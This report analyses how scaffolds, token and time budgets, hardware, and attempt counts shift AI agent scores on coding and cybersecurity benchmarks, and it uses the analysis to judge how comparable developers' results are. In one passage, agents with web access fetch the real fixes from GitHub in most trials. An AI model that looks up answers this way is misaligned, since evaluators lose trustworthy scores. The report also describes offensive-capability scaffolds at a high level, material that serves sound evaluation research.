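The scores are weaker evidence than the transcripts. Without hints, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one more task with the pseudoterminal, and GPT-4o solved three fewer. But repetition alone raised GPT-4o's score in the standard scaffold by two tasks, from 12.5% on a single attempt to 17.5% on the best of three. Both models are also far less capable than those of 2026. Still, the newline problem resembles a more recent one, OpenCode's cut-off replies, in which a scaffold detail that was harmless for some models made another fail tasks.

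### Large differences on SWE-bench Verified

Most of the larger studies use coding tests. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15. These are the largest differences, not typical ones. Epoch AI considers the scaffold the biggest single influence on scores in agentic tests, particularly for weaker models.

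Older comparisons have similar or larger gaps. Brand and Denain report that a custom scaffold raised Claude 3.7's score from 62.3% to 70.2%, and that GPT-4o scored 23% in SWE-agent but 33.2% in another scaffold, Agentless. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with Agentless. Those two R1-0528 scores come from different testers, so other settings probably differed too. Some scaffolds also write several solutions and choose the best, so part of their gain comes from extra attempts.

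On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI overhauled its scaffold, its token limits and the environments in which the tasks run, then retested key models. Their scores improved "significantly". Because all three changed at once, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the scaffold. Still, the retest shows that even a careful independent tester can understate what models can do.

Even after the upgrade, Epoch AI's score for GPT-5.1 was reportedly lower than OpenAI's. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), an informal blog post, gives 68% for Epoch AI and 76.3% for OpenAI. The post cites a thread by Epoch AI, but Epoch AI's written account of its method does not include the 68%, so that figure is second-hand.

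The post attributes the whole gap to the scaffold, but the two scores alone can't establish that. The choice of tasks could explain a little of the gap. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks, and if GPT-5.1 had solved the other 16, its score would have risen to only 69%. The programming interface used to connect to the model could explain some more. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on this test from using its newer interface instead of the common one. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reports a 23-point difference between interfaces on tau-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated customers. The remaining points could come from the scaffold, the reasoning effort or the budget.

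More recent models seem to depend less on the scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of published SWE-bench Verified scores, reports scores from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in different scaffolds. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 together, the range is only 73.2% to 77.6%, and mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines of code, scores within one percentage point of the highest result.

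But the shrinking range may reflect the test as much as the models. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard from an independent testing company, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97% in mini-SWE-agent, so no scaffold could add more than 3 points. Models may also need less help from their scaffolds because they remember some of the answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the test as increasingly contaminated, meaning that its problems or solutions have entered training data.

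On a broader set of tasks, whether stronger models vary less between scaffolds depends on the pass mark. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks. Stronger models varied much less when 80% of the marks was enough to pass, but not when only full marks counted. The correlation between a model's average score and its spread across scaffolds was -0.73 in the first case and +0.16 in the second. Difficult hacking tests often give no credit for partial success, so the scaffold may still matter on them even for a strong model.

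### Small differences in a controlled study

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, Vats and Golev (2026) found much smaller differences. They ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on the same 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger benchmark related to Terminal-Bench, with a 15-minute limit per trial.

| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus, score | MiniMax M2.5, score | Qwen, tokens per solved task | MiniMax, tokens per solved task |
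|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |

Scores differed between scaffolds by at most 2 points for Qwen and 8 for MiniMax. With 50 tasks, a 2-point difference is one task. The 95% confidence interval for the 8-point gap runs from 0 to 18 points, so the gap is barely distinguishable from chance, but the true effect could also be large.

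The design probably also made the scaffolds more alike than they are in normal use. Vats and Golev gave all three nearly the same system prompt, including the same guides to debugging and testing, but left each scaffold's tools, history handling and retry rules as they were. The study therefore measures the effect of these parts under nearly equal instructions, whereas developers who use their own scaffolds also differ in their instructions.

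The token counts differ far more than the scores. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, although the two took a similar number of turns. Some of this gap may come from how each scaffold counts tokens. Goose's total for Qwen is about 13,000 tokens per task, or about 700 per turn, which is very little for an agent that must resend its instructions and history each turn. Vats and Golev used the totals each scaffold reported, and they list token accounting among the likely causes of the gap.

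Liu and Han, who calculated costs from the tokens in each run, found smaller differences. The most expensive of their three scaffolds cost less than 10% more than the cheapest with some models and three to four times as much with another. The two studies' ratios aren't directly comparable, because providers give discounts on text that is sent again. But both studies found that a scaffold can use far more tokens than another without solving more tasks. If a test has a tight token limit, the more wasteful scaffold will run out sooner and score lower.

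Scaffolds with similar scores also failed in different ways. OpenHands-SDK was the only scaffold with failures that Vats and Golev classed as plausible but wrong solutions, 6 with Qwen and 8 with MiniMax. OpenCode ran out of time on 5 tasks with Qwen and 10 with MiniMax. A longer time limit could therefore have helped one scaffold more than another and changed their ranking. All three scaffolds did badly on the six security tasks, but that is too few tasks to show how they would compare on a hacking test.

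### How both findings can be true

Some of the large differences between scaffolds are due to chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models in four scaffolds on 15 tau-bench tasks. One model's score changed by as much as 27 points between scaffolds, or four tasks, and none of the differences was statistically significant. One combination of model and scaffold scored 13 points higher when rerun with no changes.

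Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified, and repeated many of the combinations. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold reversed the result, from pass to fail or fail to pass, on 13% of tasks in the median case. Rerunning the same scaffold also reversed 13%, while changing the model reversed 26%. No scaffold was consistently best. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 tasks in its three runs in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

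But some differences were too large to be due to chance. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points less in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds on the 447 easier tasks. The cut-off replies are a likely reason. When Liu and Han raised the cap on the affected tasks, OpenCode solved 99 of 146 trials instead of 86, an improvement just short of statistical significance. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points more in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks, in both runs, but less than 2 points more on the easier ones. So a scaffold's effect on one model is weak evidence of its effect on another, and its average effect across models can be near zero even when it raises or lowers some models' scores a lot.

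Scores tend to differ most when one of the scaffolds suits the task poorly. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from HAL, a public leaderboard for agents, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with the coding scaffold SWE-agent and 34% with a general-purpose one. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, respectively. The way testers connect a scaffold to a benchmark can matter even more. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a complete one.

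Well-made scaffolds of the same kind usually produce much closer scores. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on 36 AI research tasks in Claude Code, in each model's native scaffold and in OpenCode. With the best of three runs counted, no model's score changed by more than 0.035 between scaffolds, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the models' ranking stayed the same.

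If two developers both ran a hacking test using mature coding agents with generous limits, the scaffold would therefore most likely account for a few points of the difference between their scores, though a poor match between model and scaffold could lower a score by 10 or more. Reruns would help measure the scaffold's effect, but small tests can miss real differences. Liu and Han calculate that a pair of runs on 45 tasks has only about an even chance of detecting a 13-point difference between scaffolds. Cybench and CVE-Bench have 40 tasks each. With 445 tasks, the chance of detecting a 5-point difference is about four in five, so CyberGym, with 1,507 tasks, is much better suited to such comparisons.

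Among scaffolds other than mature coding agents, hacking tests show some very large differences in score. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, a review of such tests, describes a comparison from CVE-Bench that ran GPT-4o with different scaffolds. The model scored 2.5% with Cybench's single agent and 13% with a scaffold in which a supervisor directs specialised teams.

The 85-point difference comes from a test with 40 simulated computer networks. Claude Sonnet 4 captured at least one important target in 3 of the networks with an existing scaffold, and in 37 with Incalmo, a scaffold built by the team behind the benchmark. Incalmo lets the model give high-level orders, such as "scan" or "escalate privilege", which specialised agents turn into commands for real hacking tools. Removing the high-level orders reduced the success rate to zero. The scores measure different abilities, because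 the model has to carry out the attack itself without Incalmo but mainly has to plan it with Incalmo. Both abilities matter for safety, but a ranking that mixed the two scores would be meaningless.

### Debuggers and recompilation

Tools raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Some help a model show a skill it already has, while others supply the skill or even the answer. Extra tools can also hurt performance. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* lists a case at the software company Vercel in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%.

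In CyberGym's usual set-up, the agent tries to reproduce a flaw in a program by submitting an input that should make the program crash. The agent learns what the program did with the input but can't look inside the program while it runs. A human researcher would normally use a debugger, which pauses a program and shows what is in its memory, or would add lines to the code that print what it is doing and then recompile it (turn the source code into a runnable program).

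*Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem*, by the security company depthfirst, illustrates what such tools might add, but it isn't independent evidence because depthfirst sells security agents and tested its own system. The company tuned its agent on 50 CyberGym tasks.

| Stage of development | Success rate on the 50 tasks |
|---|---|
| Basic agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 22% |
| Basic agent with GPT-5 | 30% |
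| Explaining to the agent how the test checks its inputs | Almost 38% |
| Adding a file editor and a tool for recompiling | About 41% |
| Adding a separate agent to insert the debugging lines | 48% |
| Letting the main agent delegate small jobs | About 51% |

Each of the 50 tasks is worth 2 percentage points, so the smaller gains could be luck. The finished system scored about 53% on some 1,320 other tasks. The company advertises a 90% improvement, but that is relative to the 28% that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so part of it comes from switching to GPT-5. Soon afterwards, Anthropic reported 50% for its next model, Claude Opus 4.5, nearly matching the system's score.

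The tools themselves added only about 3 points at first, because the agent mostly ignored them and kept guessing at inputs. They became useful once a separate agent had the job of using them. depthfirst also tried a standard debugger, gdb, and found it too unwieldy for the model to use reliably. Readers therefore can't tell whether a debugger made any difference just from knowing that the agent had one.

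The agent could recompile CyberGym's programs, but depthfirst checked every final input against the original program, so the agent still had to trigger the real flaw and couldn't succeed by planting a crash. With the tools, it could find a working input by experiment, whereas in the usual set-up it has to work out much more from the source code. The company warns that its score isn't directly comparable with those of more general agents.

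### Code execution

Most hacking tests require the agent to run code, so a comparison should look at how it does so. A strong model's score may not depend much on this. When Liu and Han removed either the file-editing tools or the command line from Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 still came within one task of its usual score on the 45 hardest coding problems. However, this is one model on one test, and many of the test's bugs may be familiar from training, an advantage an agent doesn't have when it attacks a live server.

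A model can take a written test without running code. Code execution can do a calculation for the model, so the score no longer shows whether the model could have done it unaided. Allowing code execution is a fair way to estimate what a person could achieve with the model's help, as long as both developers allow it.

### Web search

Web search can help an agent legitimately by teaching it a general technique that it still has to apply to the problem. In one Cybench task, the agent has to exchange several messages with a server, which is awkward with the simple command it usually chose. *Cybench* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet used web search to look up how to communicate with network services in Python and then wrote a suitable script.

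Agents may also look up the answer instead of solving the problem. In early runs by Liu and Han, agents had web access, and in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models they fetched the real fix from GitHub, which hosts the projects' code. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access. Epoch AI blocks it too, and deletes the part of each project's history that would reveal the solution. Blocking individual websites is less reliable. Epoch AI warns that agents may find copies elsewhere and that testers have to keep updating the list of blocked sites.

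The same could happen on CyberGym, since its flaws come from public projects that have already fixed them. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes the benchmark's four levels of difficulty. Level 1 is the usual set-up. At Level 3, the agent also gets the fix, which shows exactly where the flaw was. An agent with open web access could look up the fix during a Level 1 run, which would make the run close to Level 3. The run would still be informative about attacks on systems whose owners have not installed the fix, because real attackers can read it too. But its score would not be comparable with a Level 1 score from an agent without web access.

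## Token, turn, time and hardware budgets

Two agents with equally good scaffolds can still get very different amounts of work done if testers stop them at different points. UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, a page from the manual for its Inspect software, explains that a trial that reaches its limit is still scored, nearly always as "incorrect". The score therefore doesn't distinguish an agent that was stuck from one that was a single command away from solving the task.

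### What testers count

Testers can limit a trial by time, turns, messages, tokens or cost, and two developers may choose different units. Clock time covers the whole trial, while Inspect's "working time" leaves out waits, such as when a model provider is overloaded. A turn is one reply from the model. A message limit also counts prompts and tool outputs, so an agent limited to 30 messages may get only about 15 turns. Total tokens include everything the model reads and writes, while output tokens include only what it writes, including its reasoning. Inspect can also stop a trial once it reaches a set cost.

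Reasoning effort is also a budget, because thinking uses tokens and time. Its effect depends on what else the tester limits. Suppose an agent thinks for 16,000 tokens before each short command. With a limit of a million output tokens, it gets about 60 turns, and less thinking would give it many more. If the tester limits total tokens instead, and the agent reads a 65,000-token history each turn, thinking adds only about a quarter to the tokens used per turn. Higher effort raised Grok 4.6's score on EEBench, but under a tight limit on output or time it could lower a score by leaving the agent too few turns.

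A token limit can be so low that the score doesn't measure the model's ability. On SecEval, a security test, Berriche and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% with a limit of five output tokens and 81.4% with a limit of 16. The provider's interface rejects any limit below 16, so in the first run the marking program graded error messages instead of answers.

At the other extreme, a generous limit may make no difference. Agents on PostTrainBench have ten hours to improve a language model with further training. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, the blogger joelbkr reports that several models stop after two to four hours on average.

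### Converting turns and hours into tokens

Total tokens grow faster than turns, because the scaffold resends the history each time. If every turn adds d tokens to the history, the total after n turns is roughly

total tokens ≈ d × n² / 2

If each turn adds 2,000 tokens and the model processes the whole conversation again every turn, 50 turns use about 2.5 million tokens and 100 turns use about 10 million. Doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the tokens used.

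This only works until the history fills the model's context window. At 2,000 tokens per turn, a 200,000-token window is full after 100 turns. An agent with no way to shorten its history would have to stop then, after processing about 10 million tokens in total, even if the tester allowed it 50 million.

Claude Code and OpenCode both remove this obstacle through context compaction, which summarises old history, though the agent loses any detail that the summary leaves out. The scaffold compacts the history whenever it reaches a set length, so the history grows and shrinks between two lengths and the average number of tokens per turn stays about the same. If compaction starts at 130,000 tokens and the summaries are short, an average turn uses about 65,000 tokens, and a budget of 50 million tokens allows roughly 770 turns.

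In the UK AISI study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) estimated token equivalents for the limits on two coding tests whose leaderboards cap turns or time but not tokens. They used records of their own long runs to find how many tokens each agent had used when it reached the leaderboard's limit. They then averaged these counts for each model and took the median across models.

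| Test | Leaderboard limit | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 50 turns | 473,000 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 250 turns | 16 million |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 10 minutes | 932,000 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 3.3 hours | 7.3 million |

On SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test with long tasks, agents used about 34 times as many tokens with five times as many turns. On Terminal-Bench, they used only about eight times as many tokens with 20 times as much time. Some agents probably finished well before the longer time limit, and others may have spent much of the time waiting for programs to run.

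At these rates, the 300-turn limit in ExploitBench, a hacking test, would equal about 19 million tokens, and the two-hour limit in ExploitGym, another hacking test, would equal roughly 4 to 11 million. Both estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because hacking agents may work at a different pace from coding agents. Public transcripts from these two tests would give better conversions.

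Models differ in how much they can do with the same number of tokens. On *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of chip layout, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 on average with 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million. The same amount of money also covers different numbers of tokens, depending on how they are used. In a sample price list in Inspect's manual, a million tokens from Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost $10 if the model writes them, $2 if it reads them for the first time, and 10 cents if the provider still has them stored from an earlier turn.

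### Larger budgets on five public tests

McFadyen and colleagues ran three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five public tests. All six used the same simple scaffold, with compaction at 130,000 tokens and up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning per reply. Each model had ten trials at every task, and in five of them it was told whether its answers were right. In all ten it could keep submitting answers, which by itself raised scores on all five tests.

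The team set caps of 5 to 30 million tokens per trial and recorded when each trial first produced a correct answer. The score at any smaller budget is the share of trials that had succeeded by that point, so one long run gives scores for every budget up to the cap. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) uses a similar method on Cybench, applying lower caps to finished runs, and finds that success rises with both tokens and dollars spent. Scores calculated this way may not match those from runs with a real low cap, because an agent that knows it has few tokens left may work differently.

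The next table shows how much the average score rose between the usual published budget and the study's cap. The last column, which is not in the paper, gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget. Where published budgets vary, both calculations start from the highest one.

| Test | Tasks | Usual budget, tokens | Cap, tokens | Gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
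| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench, hard questions | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

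McFadyen and colleagues don't define the ± figures. Since they average the gains across models, the figures are probably standard deviations between models. In that case, some models gained very little on FrontierMath and others gained more than 20 points. There were only 12 tasks, so the average gain of 11.7 points equals about 1.4 tasks.

Part of the gain from a bigger budget on Humanity's Last Exam comes from submitting more answers rather than from longer reasoning. The gain was 15.5 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points when it didn't. A developer who accepts only one answer per question should expect a smaller gain.

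The 1.3-point gain on Terminal-Bench came from a small budget increase, from 7.3 to 10 million tokens. The leaderboard's limit for the median task is 15 minutes, much closer to the bottom of the published range than to the top. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later post on the same research, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two coding tests by about 25%. A developer who replaced Terminal-Bench's usual time limits with a budget of 10 million tokens could therefore gain far more than 1.3 points.

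On SWE-Bench Pro, by contrast, few agents needed more tokens. Even without feedback, only 8% of trials used all 30 million, whereas 34% ran out on Terminal-Bench. The scaffold ended the other 92% of SWE-Bench Pro trials because the agent had submitted at least three answers in a row that another model judged to be the same. A flat curve can mean that agents settled on an answer early, and a scaffold that pushed them to try something new might make better use of the same budget.

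### Still improving at 50 million tokens

McFadyen and colleagues also analysed results that UK AISI had already collected on two hacking tests. One has 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with a cap of 50 million tokens. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps and a cap of 100 million. To judge whether scores were still rising at the cap, they calculated

growth at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀(2)

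Dividing the gain from the last doubling of tokens by about 0.3 converts it into percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scored 60% at 25 million tokens and 63% at 50 million, its growth would be about 10 points per tenfold increase. The team calls anything below 1 "weak remaining growth".

All ten models in the capture-the-flag test and all six on Terminal-Bench were above that line. But the line is low, because a model passes it by gaining 0.3 points in the last doubling. With 71 tasks and five trials each, that takes only two late successes out of 355 trials. The curve also can't fall, because a trial that has succeeded keeps its credit. The result shows that every model was still solving something near the cap, but not how much a larger budget would add.

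On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, probably because it could get no further, and Claude Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high score. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, an earlier snapshot of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. The earlier snapshot completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 trials, and the later one completed it in 6 of 10. A curve can therefore flatten because the test leaves little room for a higher score.

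UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives a better idea of how much the budget affects scores. UK AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, each ran some of their private tasks on models released up to November 2025. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per trial and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used methods to fit a long history into a fixed context window. About 8% of UK AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points.

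From 10 to 50 million is 2.3 doublings, so the 8% is about 3.5 percentage points per doubling. UK AISI also gives an illustration in which a model's score rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, or 5.4 points per doubling. If those rates hold, the same model would score roughly 15 to 23 points higher for a developer who allows 50 million tokens than for one who allows 2.5 million. That would be larger than most scaffold differences between mature coding agents.

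These figures indicate roughly how large the effect is, but they aren't corrections to apply to a particular score. The 8% counts tasks solved at least once, not the average success rate, and the other figure is only an illustration. UK AISI warns that it ran too few trials to estimate success rates precisely and that it can't fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. Scores also have little room to rise on tests such as Cybench, where models already score close to 100%.

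Returns may shrink at very large budgets too. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four kept improving, but at the upper end each tenfold increase in tokens added less than the one before. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, goes further and describes performance as reaching a plateau. MIRI's trend line joins the scores of different models, so it is weaker evidence than UK AISI's curves for individual models. Still, neither provides good reason to extend a curve far beyond the largest budget tested.

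Large token budgets become expensive when applied to a whole benchmark. At 50 million tokens, UK AISI's runs cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. At that average, one attempt at each of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks would cost about $15,000. Irregular suggests choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high when the budget is too small for anything to succeed, falls as successes appear, and rises again when the extra tokens mostly go to runs that won't succeed. The budget with the lowest cost per success is useful for judging whether an attack would be profitable. A tester who wants to know the most a model can do may need a larger budget, since some tasks are solved only late in a run.

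Readers can rarely estimate the budget's effect on a published score, because developers seldom state the budget. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources on the tests they used, including developers' cards and leaderboards. Of these, 69% gave no token budget, 77% gave no time limit and 93% gave no limit on turns. *CT0* (2026), a paper about a cybersecurity model, says that a Cybench score without a budget "measures the budget as much as the model", and criticizes OpenAI's and Anthropic's cards for reporting hacking scores without budgets.

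### When a shared budget hides a gap

Comparisons would be fairer if developers allowed the same number of tokens, but the results would still depend on that number. On UK AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, newer models scored higher at the token cap and gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured both patterns with a rank correlation, which is 1 if every newer model beats every older one and around 0 if age makes no difference. The correlation was 0.94 for both on these tasks. The correlation for gains from extra tokens was 0.60 on FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, 0.20 on SWE-Bench Pro, and close to 0 on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. The advantage of newer models at large budgets is therefore clearest in hacking, mathematics and command-line work.

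Newer models improved mainly by solving more tasks, often harder ones, and on most tests by solving them more consistently, rather than by doing the same work with fewer tokens. Hard tasks tend to take many tokens, so a small budget cuts off attempts at the tasks on which the models differ most.

UK AISI measures this with time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is how long a human expert would need to do tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. *More compute, more capability* gives the horizon for hacking tasks at two budgets, for one recent model and for the best models at the time.

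| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| The frontier | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |
| Difference | About 1 hour 20 minutes | About 10 hours |
| Ratio | 3 | 3.5 |

On a task that takes an expert eight hours, neither the best models nor the other model would be reliable with 2.5 million tokens. With 50 million, only the best models would be. A benchmark of such tasks could show a small gap between the models at the lower budget and a wide one at the higher.

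However, the ratio between the two horizons hardly changes, because the larger budget multiplied the frontier horizon by about seven and the other by about six. The 14-hour figure is also uncertain. The longest task in the set takes 12 hours, according to UK AISI's earlier post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, so unless UK AISI has since added longer tasks, the estimate is longer than any task it tested.

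The token budget also affects how fast AI appears to improve. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that the time horizon of frontier models doubles every 40 to 50 days with a budget of 50 million tokens, compared with every 67 to 91 days with 2.5 million.

A small budget can keep a gap between models visible. UK AISI used a cap of 2.5 million tokens for its long-running comparison of models because, without one, the newest models succeeded so often that it couldn't calculate their horizons. It accepts that the cap understates what they can do. Six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Under the cap, Mythos Preview solved all six every time, while GPT-5.5 solved five every time but was less reliable on the sixth. Without the cap, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time, and the gap on these tasks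 disappeared.

These results also suggest that UK AISI's rule of thumb for judging whether a budget is big enough may overstate how many tokens the newest models need, especially on self-contained tasks. UK AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in line with the time a person needs, with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with less than 30 million tokens. But Mythos Preview needed no more than 2.5 million for tasks of eight hours or more.

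### Memory and processors

An agent works inside a container, a sealed-off environment with a share of a computer's memory and processing power. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic varied only this share, running the same Claude model in the same scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six hardware allowances. The score rose by 6 points from the benchmark's recommended allowance for each task to no cap.

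Anthropic started the experiment because its scores didn't match the public leaderboard and up to 6% of its tasks were crashing. Its system guaranteed each container the recommended amount of memory and shut the container down if it used more, so a program that briefly went slightly over could end the whole trial. The leaderboard's system lets containers exceed their allowance temporarily.

At first, extra memory mainly prevented these crashes. When Anthropic tripled the allowance, errors caused by the hardware fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the change in score was small enough to be due to chance. Most of the agents that had crashed would have given a wrong answer anyway.

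Beyond three times the recommendation, the extra memory began to help agents solve tasks. Going from that level to no cap reduced errors by another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost 4, so more than 2 points of the gain must have come from something other than avoided crashes. Anthropic attributes those points to approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages or running demanding automated test suites.

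On one statistics task, some models begin by installing the usual Python packages for data analysis. This works with a generous memory allowance, but with a tight one the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the model has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch with Python's built-in tools and never reach the limit. Changing only the memory allowance could therefore reverse the ranking of two models on this task.

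The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where the tasks need less memory. Anthropic tried up to five times the baseline memory on 227 problems, with ten trials each, and the score rose by 1.54 points. Scores moved in the same direction for its other models, but it didn't test other companies' models rigorously. The experiment included no hacking tests, but some hacking tasks probably depend on hardware too, since an agent may need to recompile a large program or try a huge number of inputs.

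Hardware can also interact with time limits. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because models respond more slowly when their servers are busy, but it hasn't measured the effect. It recommends being sceptical of leaderboard gaps under 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their hardware settings. GPT-5.5-Cyber's 1.8-point lead over Claude Mythos 5 on CyberGym is under that threshold.

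## Number of attempts and feedback between them

Developers use "attempts" for three different practices. A tester may run each task several times and average the results, which makes the score steadier but no higher on average. A tester may instead count a task as solved if any of several independent trials solves it, which can raise the score but not lower it. Or a tester may let the agent submit several answers within one trial, with or without telling it whether each was right.

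*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) is a hacking test built on flaws that organisations had paid outsiders to report. It gave agents up to three attempts at each task but only one submission per attempt. An agent with one attempt and three submissions would face a different test, because it could learn from its earlier answers.

Of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked, 56% didn't give the number of trials per task and 46% didn't give the number of submissions per trial.

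### Averaging to reduce luck

Suppose a benchmark has 40 tasks. A model has a 0.9 chance of solving each of 20 tasks, a 0.2 chance on each of another 10, and no chance on the last 10. Its expected score is 50%. With one trial per task, luck would typically move the score by about 4.6 points (one standard deviation). Averaging ten trials per task would reduce this to about 1.5 points without changing the expected score.

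OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) reports CVE-Bench scores as pass@1 averaged over three trials per task. It covers 34 of the benchmark's 40 tasks because OpenAI had trouble moving the test to its own systems. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and the earlier GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. With 102 trials per model, the difference is about three successes, which could easily be luck.

OpenAI uses CVE-Bench to judge whether a model can attack consistently, which is one of the skills it requires for a High rating in cybersecurity. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High but had decided that GPT-5.2-Codex was not consistent enough. OpenAI considers other evidence too, but if CVE-Bench decided the matter, the difference between the two ratings depended on about three successes.

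The same design may explain GPT-5.5's CVE-Bench score of 93.1%, which matches 95 successes in 102 trials. If OpenAI again ran only 34 of the 40 tasks and GPT-5.5 would have failed the other six, its score on the full set would be 79%. That is about twice Grok 4.6's 39.8%, so the missing tasks can't explain most of the gap between the two models.

### How pass@k works

If a model has a chance p of solving a task in one trial, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent trials is

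1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

because it has to fail k times in a row to miss the task. pass@k is the average of this chance over all the tasks.

Testers don't know p, so they have to estimate pass@k from the trials they run. They could run exactly k trials per task and check for a success, but the result would be noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex coding model, ran a larger number of trials, n, and counted the successes, c. Their estimate for each task is

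pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. C(n − c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only failures. The fraction is therefore the share of choices with no success, and subtracting it from 1 gives the share with at least one. This estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, a tester can also use one set of 200 trials to estimate pass@1, pass@10 and pass@100.

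With 16 trials per task, for example, the estimates are as follows.

| Successes in 16 trials | pass@1 | pass@12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 6.3% | 75% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 95% |
| 3 | 18.8% | 99.3% |
| 8 | 50% | 100% |

There are 1,820 ways to choose 12 trials from 16. If only one trial succeeded, 1,365 of those choices include it, so the task gets 75% of the credit it would get if all 16 had succeeded.

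Chen and colleagues show that substituting the measured success rate for p in the formula, instead of counting, gives a biased estimate, which is too low on average. For one success in 16, it gives a pass@12 of 54% instead of 75%. The bias arises because the formula's curve flattens as p rises, so an unlucky count lowers the result more than an equally lucky one raises it.

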